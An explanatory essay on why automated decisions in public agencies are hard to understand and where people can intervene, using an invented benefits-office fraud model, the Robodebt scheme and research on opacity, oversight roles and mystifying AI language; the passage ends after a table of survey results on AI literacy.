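# Why automated decisions are hard to understand, and how software can be opened to human intervention

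## What an automated decision is made of

Public agencies and companies use software to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a visa or whose loan application is rejected. An automated decision system consists of the software, data, people and procedures that together produce such decisions, with a computer carrying out some or all of the steps. The person a decision concerns is the decision subject. Decision subjects often cannot find out how or why a system produced its result, and neither can many of the staff who supervise it. Researchers call this opacity, and it has several causes, some technical and some due to secrecy. It can also be hard to find the steps at which a person could still change the outcome.

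The software behind an automated decision can be simple. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tells federal departments which systems the country's rules cover. These range from fixed rules to machine learning, and include systems that give an officer a score, summary or recommendation before the officer makes the final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) also counts systems that don't use AI. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) includes even spreadsheets and paper forms. In one of its examples, a formula in an Excel file cut Medicaid benefits (public health cover) by 20 or 30 per cent for 3,600 people in Idaho with developmental and intellectual disabilities. A court later held the cuts unconstitutional.

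Canada leaves out software that only automates a calculation or applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. That seems right for an age check, but the Idaho formula was arithmetic too, so it matters who chose the formula and how much judgment went into it.

### An invented benefits office

The example from here on is an invented benefits office with invented numbers. It handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 100 are fraudulent.

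The input data for each claim are the answers on the form and the records the office already holds. The system first applies written rules to check basic eligibility. It then scores each claim from 0 to 1 using a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules a programmer wrote. A higher score means the claim more closely resembles past fraud. The system flags any claim that scores at or above a threshold, which the office has set at 0.70. At that setting, it flags 400 claims.

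After a claim is flagged, payment stops after 48 hours unless one of two reviewers acts, for example by clearing the claim. Stopping the payment is the default action, which is what the system does if no person acts. A reviewer's job is to check a system's outputs and act on them. An override happens when a reviewer replaces the output in one case. A claimant who has lost a payment can appeal, and another official then looks at the case again.

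| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 320 | 9,580 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and only about 3 per cent of the honest ones, but four flags in five fall on honest people. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the fraudulent claims the model catches.

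A real office would not have this table, because its reviewers see only the 400 flagged claims. Nobody learns that 20 of the other 9,600 are fraudulent. To estimate that number, the office would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes a planning method for managers of fraud departments that includes such random audits and accounts for the reviewers' time they take. Each audit uses a unit of that time immediately, but the office may not find out whether the claim was fraudulent until much later.

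### Rules, models and thresholds

Simplified code for the office might look like this:

```
# Written rule: a person chose the condition and the number
if age < 18:
    refuse(claim)

# Learned model: fitting to past claims produced these four numbers
total = -3.1 + 0.8*address_changes + 1.9*late_documents + 0.4*employers
score = 1 / (1 + exp(-total))

# Threshold and default action: people chose 0.70 and 48
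if score >= 0.70:
    flag(claim)
    stop_payment(claim, after_hours=48, unless=reviewer_acts)
```

A claimant who has moved house twice, sent one document late and had one employer in the past year gets a total of −3.1 + 1.6 + 1.9 + 0.4 = 0.8. The next line converts any total to a score between 0 and 1, here 0.69, just under the threshold. A second employer raises the total to 1.2 and the score to 0.77, which is over the threshold, so the clock starts.

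If the claimant asks why the age limit is 18, an official can point to the regulation. But no one at the office decided that a late document should count for 1.9. The official can only explain that this number, together with the other three, best matched the outcomes in the office's old files. A reader can still follow the sum with three inputs, but not the calculation in a model with hundreds of interacting inputs.

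The model only produces a score. The last three lines, which are ordinary written rules, turn the score into a consequence, such as stopping a payment. The manual for scikit-learn, a free and widely used machine-learning library, makes the same separation in *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, between a statistical problem (what is the chance of rain tomorrow?) and a decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). If the programmer doesn't set a threshold, the library uses a probability of 0.5, so an office may be using a threshold it has never discussed, and one that, according to the manual, "may not be optimal for the task at hand".

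The score also ranks claims by suspicion without directly giving the probability of fraud. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explains that scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of cases scoring 0.95, for instance, belong to the class in question. If this office's scores were calibrated, at least about 280 of its 400 flagged claims would be fraudulent, but there are only 100 fraudulent claims in the whole month. A reviewer who reads a score of 0.70 as a 70 per cent chance of fraud will therefore be far more suspicious of the claimant than the figures justify.

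Thresholds also determine which cases a person sees. The *Framework* paper uses two. The system decides alone below the lower one and above the upper one, and people review the uncertain cases in between. The benefits office sends its reviewers every case at 0.70 or above, including the near-certain ones. Either arrangement could suit a given office. In both, someone has decided before any claim arrives which claimants get a human reviewer.

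### Before, during and after the decision

An intervention point is a step at which an identified person can change, delay or stop what the system does, with a real effect on the outcome. A screen that only lets a manager view the month's flags is not an intervention point. A "request review" button is not one either if no one has to read the messages it sends.

People shape an automated decision before it is made by choosing the inputs, the threshold, the 48 hours and the default action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment. A person can still control it by adjusting its sensitivity in advance. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight, provided someone can observe the system's behavior and revise the setting. If no one can revisit a choice during the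 system's life, they consider it only design.

During a decision, people act through review, which is the purpose of the 48 hours. By Baum and Laux's criterion, this is real-time supervision even if it takes two days, because a reviewer can step in before the output takes effect. For the same reason, the EDPS considers this the stage at which oversight can have the greatest consequence. That is plausible for a single claimant, but design has a greater effect across the whole caseload. A manager who moves the threshold changes the treatment of every claim that scores between the old setting and the new one, whereas a reviewer who clears a claim helps one household.

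After a decision, the decision subject can appeal. An appeal can restore a payment, but only after the claimant has gone without it for some time. The office can also audit its past decisions. Baum and Laux point out that such periodic review affects the system's future behaviour, for example through a change of settings, but leaves the decisions already made as they were. An office that audits its decisions but allows no appeals could therefore improve its system without ever repaying anyone. The EDPS is also concerned that auditing only a sample may be unfair, because errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

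### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human control usually distinguish a person "in the loop", who must act in each case, from a person "on the loop", who watches and may step in.

People use "human in the loop" more loosely than that, partly because the phrase comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and to machine learning, where people's answers help to train the model. The phrase can therefore describe both someone who labels photographs for a training set and someone who approves a missile strike.

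Baum and Laux replace the spatial metaphor of the loop with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. They illustrate the difference with Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, although they are consecutive steps towards automation on the scale. The benefits office example suggests they are right.

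The office's 48-hour rule is a veto window, so its reviewers are on the loop. If both are ill for a month, the system stops payment on all 400 flagged claims, 320 of them honest, without anyone reading a file. Suppose the office rewrites the last line of the code so that payment stops only when a reviewer confirms the flag. The reviewers are then in the loop, and if they are ill for a month, all 400 claimants still get paid, including the 80 fraudsters. The model, scores and threshold are the same in both versions, so the default action alone determines whether honest claimants or the office lose money when reviewers are absent.

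Another problem with the veto arrangement is that a reviewer who studies a file, agrees with the flag and leaves it alone produces the same result as one who never opened the file. Baum and Laux accept that careful review has value even when the reviewer does not intervene, because the reviewer would have challenged a bad output. But the office cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the reviewer was careful. A compulsory sign-off would at least leave a record, although a reviewer who clicked "approve" without thinking would still count as in the loop.

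One system usually contains several of these roles in different processes. In the benefits office, the reviewers are on the loop for stopped payments. The appeals official is in the loop, because no appeal ends without a ruling. Nobody reviews the 9,600 unflagged claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" for people who set objectives and look at overall results, which fits the manager who chose 0.70. It recommends combining the roles according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that involve more than a certain sum of money or affect vulnerable people. The office could, for instance, keep its veto window for most claims and require a reviewer's approval before it stops a disabled claimant's payment.

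*Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the loop metaphor altogether. It traces the metaphor to diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which signals travel to the machine and back to the operator, and argues that decision systems have no such return path. The objection is fair as a warning, because the phrase "in the loop" can suggest that one exists. When the benefits office wrongly stops a payment, no feedback reaches the model or the reviewers unless someone has built a channel for it. The objection does not affect the causal definitions, which depend only on what happens when the person does nothing.

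### Understanding a system and having power over it

People who complain that they cannot control an automated system may mean that they do not understand it or that they cannot change what it does. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists access to information and the ability to override among its separate conditions for effective oversight, and its cases show why meeting one does not ensure the other is met.

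In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but its members had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, however well they understood it. The developer who fitted the benefits office's model may similarly know all four numbers but have no power to release a payment.

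The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had access to the controls, but according to the EDPS, their training had left them with too little understanding of the automated systems, and too much reliance on them, to fly the aircraft manually when those systems failed. Judges in the Basque Country can decide cases of partner violence as they see fit, and since 2010 they have had a tool that scores the risk of severe violence. Reportedly, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some followed them uncritically. A benefits reviewer who has a "clear" button but sees only a score of "0.77" is not much better placed to judge a case.

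The two problems need different fixes. The developer needs authority, which a better explanation of the score would not provide, and the reviewer needs to know when to press the button. The problems can also occur together. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal right to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Better guidance would not have lifted a manager's ban, and lifting the ban alone would have left advisers guessing which categories were wrong.

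## Why outsiders cannot follow the process

When a claimant asks the benefits office why it stopped her payment, the office may refuse to tell her, or it may give her code that she can't read. The decision may also rest on a score from a calculation with so many interacting parts that nobody, including the programmers, can explain the result. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these three forms of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems that classify and rank, such as credit scores and spam filters. The distinction matters because a remedy for one form often does nothing for another. For example, a court can order an agency to release its code, but this doesn't help a claimant who can't read it.

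### Secrecy

Companies and agencies often know how their systems work but don't disclose it. Sometimes the public doesn't even know a system exists. Foryciarz, Leufer and Szymielewicz (2020) point out that much of what people know about automated decisions in European public services comes from investigations by journalists and campaign groups. They also describe iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to build an automated lie detector for border checks. When Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's ethics assessment, the authorities refused because they considered it commercial information. Neither the European Commission nor the developers offered a technical reason why outsiders could not inspect the software.

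Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would let people cheat or rivals copy. New York City officials give both reasons for not disclosing how the city's lottery, which combines priority rules with random numbers, assigns children to schools. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) find both defences weaker than they sound.

Disclosure causes serious cheating, or "gaming", only if four conditions all hold. The system must rely on an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation wants to know. The disclosure must concern something people can change, and the change must be worth the money or effort it takes. Finally, the change must make people look more eligible without making them so.

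If the benefits office published its formula, everyone would learn that a late document adds 1.9 to the total. A fraudster could then game the formula by sending every document on time, which takes little effort and would make him look more honest. An honest claimant who did the same would only be preventing a mistake about herself, and Cofone and Strandburg count that as a benefit of disclosure. Hardly anyone would turn down a second job or stay in an unsuitable flat to lower their total. The office therefore has some reason to hide the part about late documents, but much less reason to hide the rest of the formula. It has no reason to hide what it trained the model to predict, or which old files it used, because claimants cannot change either.

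The usual economic argument for trade secrecy is that it lets a developer earn back its investment before competitors copy the work. That argument fails when an agency builds a system itself with public money, and it is weak when the agency has already paid a developer to build one to order. It is stronger for an off-the-shelf product sold to many customers. Even then, Cofone and Strandburg see a problem with how long the protection lasts. Competitors can buy an ordinary product and take it apart, so most industrial secrets are eventually discovered. But a decision system produces only individual decisions about different people, and no competitor can collect enough of the benefits office's letters to reconstruct its formula.

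An organisation can also reveal different things to different people. An auditor bound by confidentiality could see every weight, claimants could learn which facts about them count, and the public could see how often the system is wrong.

### Code that few people can read

Publishing material about a system helps only people who can read it. Burrell's second form of opacity is the lack of technical training, which keeps most people affected by the decisions from understanding these systems, as well as many of the judges, journalists and managers who have to deal with them. The benefits office's code is only about ten lines long, but many readers would not understand `exp(-total)`.

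Wider teaching of programming would help in the long run, but a claimant with a stopped payment needs someone to translate the system's numbers into plain language now. "A late document counts against you more than twice as much as a change of address" fairly describes two of the office's numbers without mathematics. Foryciarz and colleagues argue that the public does not need to follow every computational step. People need to know the designers' choices, assumptions and trade-offs, which the designers can write down in ordinary language.

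People without training also struggle to tell a complicated system from a simple one. Foryciarz and colleagues note that many systems notorious for bias used old and fairly readable statistical methods, such as regression and decision trees. Commentators still called them black boxes, which gave their designers an excuse not to explain them.

### Calculations too large to reason about

Burrell's third form would remain even if every organisation published its code and every citizen could program. Learned models can weigh many inputs at once, and people do not reason that way. She illustrates the mismatch with two small programs.

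One is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A neural network passes its inputs, in this case the shades of the pixels, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies what it receives by fitted numbers, adds up the results and sends a signal to the next layer. Burrell examined which pixels most affected each unit in the middle layer, and found that no unit detected a loop, a horizontal bar or a diagonal line. The network therefore did not divide the task as a person might, for example by describing an 8 as two closed loops, one on top of the other. The size of the calculation adds to the difficulty. A picture of just 20 by 20 pixels has 400 inputs, so a middle layer of 25 units needs 10,000 fitted numbers for the first step alone, and none of them means anything on its own, even to someone who can read the file.

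Burrell's other program is a spam filter with much simpler arithmetic. It gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message, ignoring their order. She considers the "Nigerian 419" email, in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it abroad. A human reader recognises the scam from the story. The filter has no representation of the story and adds up many small contributions, often from words that are banal on their own. A person could check the addition and still not learn what is wrong with the email.

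The spam filter and the benefits office's model are both weighted sums, but the filter is harder to follow because it has far more inputs. The office's model uses three, so "mostly because of the late document" explains much of a decision. The filter uses thousands of words, so any explanation short enough to be useful leaves out most of the sum. Developers face this limit as well as claimants. They can use a model with fewer and more meaningful inputs, or produce an approximate explanation afterwards. Burrell also mentions a blunter remedy, keeping machine learning out of certain critical decisions.

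### One decision, many owners

All three of Burrell's forms of opacity can affect a program that a single team wrote and runs. But decisions often pass through several organisations, which creates a fourth cause of opacity, because each may understand its own part while nobody understands the whole.

The claimant from the previous section who had moved twice scored 0.69, just under the threshold. Suppose the office takes its count of address changes from a records program that another department wrote decades ago. When a clerk corrects a misspelt street name, the program counts it as a move. The claimant now has three recorded moves, her total rises to 1.6 and her score to 0.83, and the system flags her. The company that fitted the model knows that each move adds 0.8. The records department may still know how its program counts moves. The reviewer sees only 0.83. Even if all three answered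 her questions honestly, the claimant would not find out that she lost her payment because a clerk corrected a spelling.

To follow the process, somebody needs the authority to question all of these organisations, and a record that connects the score to the data and program versions behind it. More openness by one organisation would not be enough. The process is harder to follow if a system was bought from outside under a contract that keeps its details confidential. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who found that agency officials often could not explain their systems in court because they did not know how the systems worked.

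### Robodebt

Logic simple enough to check with a pocket calculator can also be opaque. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. According to the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

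Australian law bases a welfare payment on what the person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals employers reported, often for a whole year. The department's software compared these totals with the income people had declared. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software generally spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

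A hypothetical worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She claims benefit only while out of work and declares her income correctly. In this example, the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 150 dollars.

| Dollars per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
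| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged income | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | 75 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 425 |

Thirteen apparent overpayments of 425 dollars make 5,525, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to 6,077.50, although she owes nothing. The average gives the right total for the year but the wrong income for every fortnight. Averaging would have been harmless for someone with steady earnings, but the people who need benefits for part of a year are those who move in and out of work.

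The department had matched its data with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch had only prompted an inquiry. Staff selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact pay details. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

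Robodebt replaced this inquiry with a demand that recipients disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for earnings five years old, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. To push people online, the department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistle-blower says officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the first online phase.

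After the full launch in September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. In its pilots only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so the commission concluded that about 60 per cent of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online programme.

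Newspapers had already reported many false debts by then, but the government defended the scheme for almost three more years. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before settling a case in which the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. It later refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion in debts. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

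The confusion came from missing information and scattered responsibility, not from difficult mathematics. The debt notices did not explain the sum. The website asked people to confirm their employer's figure without warning them that the software would then average it. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the department's way of assessing income would not change. One department ran the scheme, another was responsible for the welfare law, and a third agency supplied the data. When the tax office tried to find out how its data was being used, the lack of openness in the department running the scheme frustrated the attempt. Telling people "we divide your yearly income by 26" would have let thousands of them see the mistake for themselves.

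### Opacity as a choice

Cofone and Strandburg explain this kind of behaviour as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, which has its own interests and knows more about the work. In their account the public is the principal, and the organisation that builds or uses a decision system is the agent. An agency may want to announce savings, or may not want to spend money on improving a poor system. If outsiders can't examine the system, they can't tell whether the agency is serving them or itself. The public should therefore not accept the agency's reasons for secrecy at face value, even if some of them are true.

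Their argument also covers systems that really are hard to understand. An organisation whose model is too complex to explain chose that model, and a readable one, in which a person can follow the path from input to output, often performs nearly as well. An organisation that keeps the complex model can still disclose the model's purpose, training data and error rates. Foryciarz and colleagues add less respectable reasons for choosing an unreadable model: it sounds advanced to funders, it saves the work of preparing the data carefully, and it makes scrutiny easier to avoid.

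Readable models do not always perform nearly as well as opaque ones. Cofone and Strandburg accept that researchers have documented trade-offs between performance and readability, and one of the studies they cite concerns fraud detection, the benefits office's own task. They also quote the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that a transparent model may win doctors' trust at the expense of better health care. For some tasks, such as reading handwritten digits for a post office, the gap is so large that a readable formula would not be worth the extra errors. When Yann LeCun and colleagues compared methods of reading handwritten digits in 1998, a simple weighted sum of the pixels got about 12 per cent wrong, while their best neural networks got less than 1 per cent wrong.

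But while anyone can check a digit reader by looking at the digit, nobody can tell by looking at a claimant whether she is a fraudster, so a reviewer who doubts a fraud score needs some reason to overrule it. If a complex model caught 88 of the office's 100 fraudulent claims instead of 80, with the same 400 flags, the office would stop eight more frauds a month and wrongly flag 312 honest people instead of 320. But those 312 people, and the reviewers deciding whether to clear them, would get a much poorer explanation of why the system flagged them. A reasonable person might accept or refuse that exchange. Without a legal duty to disclose, the office makes the choice alone, and the public may never learn that there was a choice. A better complex model therefore weakens the case for insisting on readability but not the case for disclosure.

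Cofone and Strandburg would begin with an "error profile", a breakdown of how often the system is wrong, in which direction and for which groups. Suppose 990 of the office's honest claimants, or a tenth, are under 25, but this group accounts for half of the 320 whom the system wrongly flags. The system then flags 16 per cent of honest young claimants and less than 2 per cent of honest older ones. The office can publish those figures without revealing the system's weights. Under the proposal, a gap this large would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, but the office could rebut that presumption by justifying the pattern.

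An error profile is only as accurate as the checks behind it. The office cannot count the honest people it flags if its reviewers never open the files, and it cannot count missed fraud without random audits. A claimant also cannot learn from the profile why her own payment stopped. But a profile might have been enough to reveal the problem with Robodebt. The pilot results already suggested that most of the debts were unreliable, and an outsider who saw them could have known something was wrong without seeing the code.

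### What publishing the code leaves undone

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), argue that being able to see inside a system does not guarantee that people can govern it. They may see its parts and still not understand it, because much of what a system does depends on the institutions and people around it. Even if they do understand it, they may have no power to change the result.

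The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies, examined Robodebt's business rules in 2017 and reported that they accurately reflected the law. He could not tell from the rules that in 2014 the responsible department's own lawyers had doubted whether averaging was lawful. The department first withheld their advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman's partial access thus gave ministers and officials a report that they went on to cite as proof that Robodebt was legal.

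Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to individual debts, understood the problem much better. Several ruled that averaging alone could not prove that someone owed money. The department recalculated the debts in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. One such ruling relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. After that ruling, in 2018, outside solicitors told the government in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it.

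These episodes support Ananny and Crawford, but publication can still help if some person or body can act on what is disclosed. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the commission found that this made them easier to ignore. If the decisions had been public, the next claimant's lawyer could have cited them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain their automated processes in plain language, open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, considers the resulting reforms better at protecting individual rights than at removing the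 structural causes of such schemes. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that neither the new legal framework nor the audit body had appeared. It added that in some newer automated assessments, an official or tribunal member who reviews a decision can only order a fresh assessment by the same system. That may help someone whose data were wrong, but not someone harmed by a rule such as income averaging.

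## How language and trust in computers make decisions seem mysterious

Australian officials could have explained Robodebt in one sentence but chose not to. Organisations can also obscure a system while talking about it at length. Mystification means presenting a system as if its workings were beyond human understanding or its results beyond human choice. Listeners draw conclusions from that description and then stop asking some questions.

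In the invented benefits office, this could happen three times before a claimant loses her payment:

| Who speaks to whom | Words | What the listener concludes | Question nobody asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier to manager | "Our AI sees fraud that people miss" | The model is better than the staff | How many honest claims does it flag? |
| Manager to reviewers, in a label on the screen | "Fraud risk: high" | This claimant is probably a fraudster | What share of flagged claims are fraudulent? |
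| Office to claimant | "The system has identified an issue with your claim" | The computer has found something she did wrong | Who decided to stop payments at 0.70? |

These speakers can mislead without lying. One in five flagged claims is fraudulent, compared with one in a hundred overall, so "high" is true as a comparison. But a reviewer may read it as "probably guilty", which is wrong for most flagged claimants. The office could instead tell the claimant that a formula gave her claim 0.77, partly because one document arrived late, and that managers chose to stop payments at 0.70. She could then dispute the late document or the managers' choice.

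### Magical and certain at once

Campolo and Crawford's *Enchanted Determinism* (2020) describes a stronger form of mystification around deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. People call these networks magical because nobody can fully explain why they work so well, yet treat their outputs as settled facts, including facts about a person that no human could see. Campolo and Crawford argue that this combination protects the makers. If a system does harm, they can say they couldn't have known, and as long as it performs well, they can answer critics by pointing to its accuracy.

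Enchanted determinism arises when a system works, at least by the measure its makers chose, whereas ordinary hype covers up for products that don't work.

The term plays on the sociologist Max Weber's description of modern life as disenchanted, meaning that people assume no mysterious forces are at work, even in machines they don't understand. A tram passenger usually has no idea what makes the tram move, but she assumes that somebody could tell her. In Weber's words, "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation". Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet experts cannot give the kind of full explanation that the passenger assumes is available.

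Some of the talk of magic comes from AI researchers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said of deep learning's success that "it's still a kind of magic". François Chollet, then at Google, complained of "folklore and magic spells" in the way researchers adjust their programs, and his colleague Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy. Campolo and Crawford treat all these remarks as one pattern of speech. That seems too broad, because Chollet and Rahimi were asking their own field for better science, while a salesman who says "magic" wants to discourage customers' questions.

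Campolo and Crawford's first case is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. A reporter for *Wired* described its most famous move as beautiful and as one that no human would make, and wrote of the "mysterious talents" of AI. They reply that the program had trained on a huge collection of past games and was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale no player could match. This answers the suggestion of genius, but they overstate what the program did when they add that it analysed every possible move, because Go has far too many continuations for any computer to check. A Go player also could not learn from their description why the move was good.

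Their other main case, unlike the game of Go, concerns people. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University took photographs from an American dating site on which users had stated their sexual orientation. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler statistical model used those numbers to predict whether the person was gay. Wang and Kosinski reported 81 per cent accuracy for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges recruited online. The two researchers concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret.

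The percentages do not establish that. Wang and Kosinski could not explain what the model had picked up, though they suggested a disputed theory about hormones before birth and said only that their results were consistent with it. The photographs showed only white people, and people choose their dating photographs with care, so the model may have responded partly to grooming or pose. Even if the model is right about 81 per cent of gay men and 81 per cent of straight men, about four in five of the men it labels gay will be straight if 5 men in every 100 are gay. This happens for the same reason that most of the people the benefits office flags are honest.

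Campolo and Crawford show convincingly that people talk about AI in this way. They are less convincing on the consequences, because they describe no case in which a maker escaped liability by claiming that its system was mysterious. An experiment by Petersen and Almor gives the idea some support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, reports that describing an AI system to people as an agent or as an instrument affected how they divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

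### Names that promise too much

Computer scientists have worried about such language since the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what people typed. If someone wrote a sentence beginning "I am", the program could copy the rest into a question beginning "How long have you been". People thought it understood them anyway, a tendency researchers still call the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that once somebody explains such a program in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks he could have written it himself. This works for programs that can be explained briefly, such as ELIZA or the benefits office's formula, but it is harder to do with a large neural network. Freire and colleagues also suspect that better performance may strengthen the ELIZA effect.

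In the 1970s, Drew McDermott warned that programmers could mislead themselves with the names they gave their code. He called names such as UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics", because a programmer who gives that name to a piece of code may start to believe that the code understands. The name does not change what the computer does. If the benefits office's developer renamed `score` to `fraud_probability`, the system would flag the same claims, but reviewers would be even more likely to misread the score as a probability. The name `resemblance_to_past_fraud` would be clumsier but more accurate.

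Words can also mislead by having two meanings. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) discusses familiar words that AI researchers have given narrow technical definitions. The public hears the familiar meaning, and a speaker who is challenged can retreat to the technical one. The paper calls this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting".

One example from LaCroix and colleagues is the word "reasoning". Wei and colleagues found that language models do better on some problems when they produce intermediate steps before the answer. Their paper's text left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the method "elicits reasoning". Another example is "agent", which in everyday use suggests someone who deliberates and can deserve blame. LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" system as a loop that generates text,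 calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but developers usually measure it with much narrower stand-ins, such as how well a system matches recorded preferences.

LaCroix and colleagues think it is enough that the ambiguity is foreseeable and that funders, editors and investors reward it, even if speakers don't always intend to mislead. This makes their account more believable but harder to test. "Work" and "force" also have narrow technical meanings in physics, and few people complain. To show that "agent" does more harm than "force", someone would have to measure what readers take each word to mean. LaCroix and colleagues' paper is a philosophical analysis and doesn't include such measurements.

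Software companies also use pictures to make AI seem magical. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 programs and apps over four months. The most common symbol was a spark, and designers often added mauve gradients, a colour scheme people associate with magic. A spark doesn't show users what will happen if they press it, as a printer icon does, or what the feature can't do.

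Beignon and colleagues' best example is Qwant, a search engine whose AI-written "flash" answer appeared well after the ordinary search results. A user who expects magic cannot tell whether the delay is normal or whether she did something wrong. If the answer is poor, she may keep trying other wordings in search of the trick, and the failure starts to seem like her fault. The researchers did not test any of this on users, and they gathered their examples mainly from software that they and their contacts used. Magical imagery can also be harmless. Photoshop has had a "magic wand" for decades, and users see at once which part of the picture it has selected, whereas a claimant cannot check a fraud score that way.

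### What people do with such beliefs

The largest set of studies on this question concerns consumers. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. In four polls, 64 to 74 per cent of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives whom the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

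The researchers mostly found that people who knew more about AI were less receptive to it. They first compared 27 countries, using an index of AI skills and a survey on whether people thought AI products would help them. When a country's skills score was twice as high, agreement tended to be about 6 percentage points lower on average, or a little under 4 after adjusting for human development. In six further studies, they gave 4,746 people a multiple-choice test about AI and measured their receptivity in different ways.

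| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per point on the AI test |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.04 |
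| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.05 |
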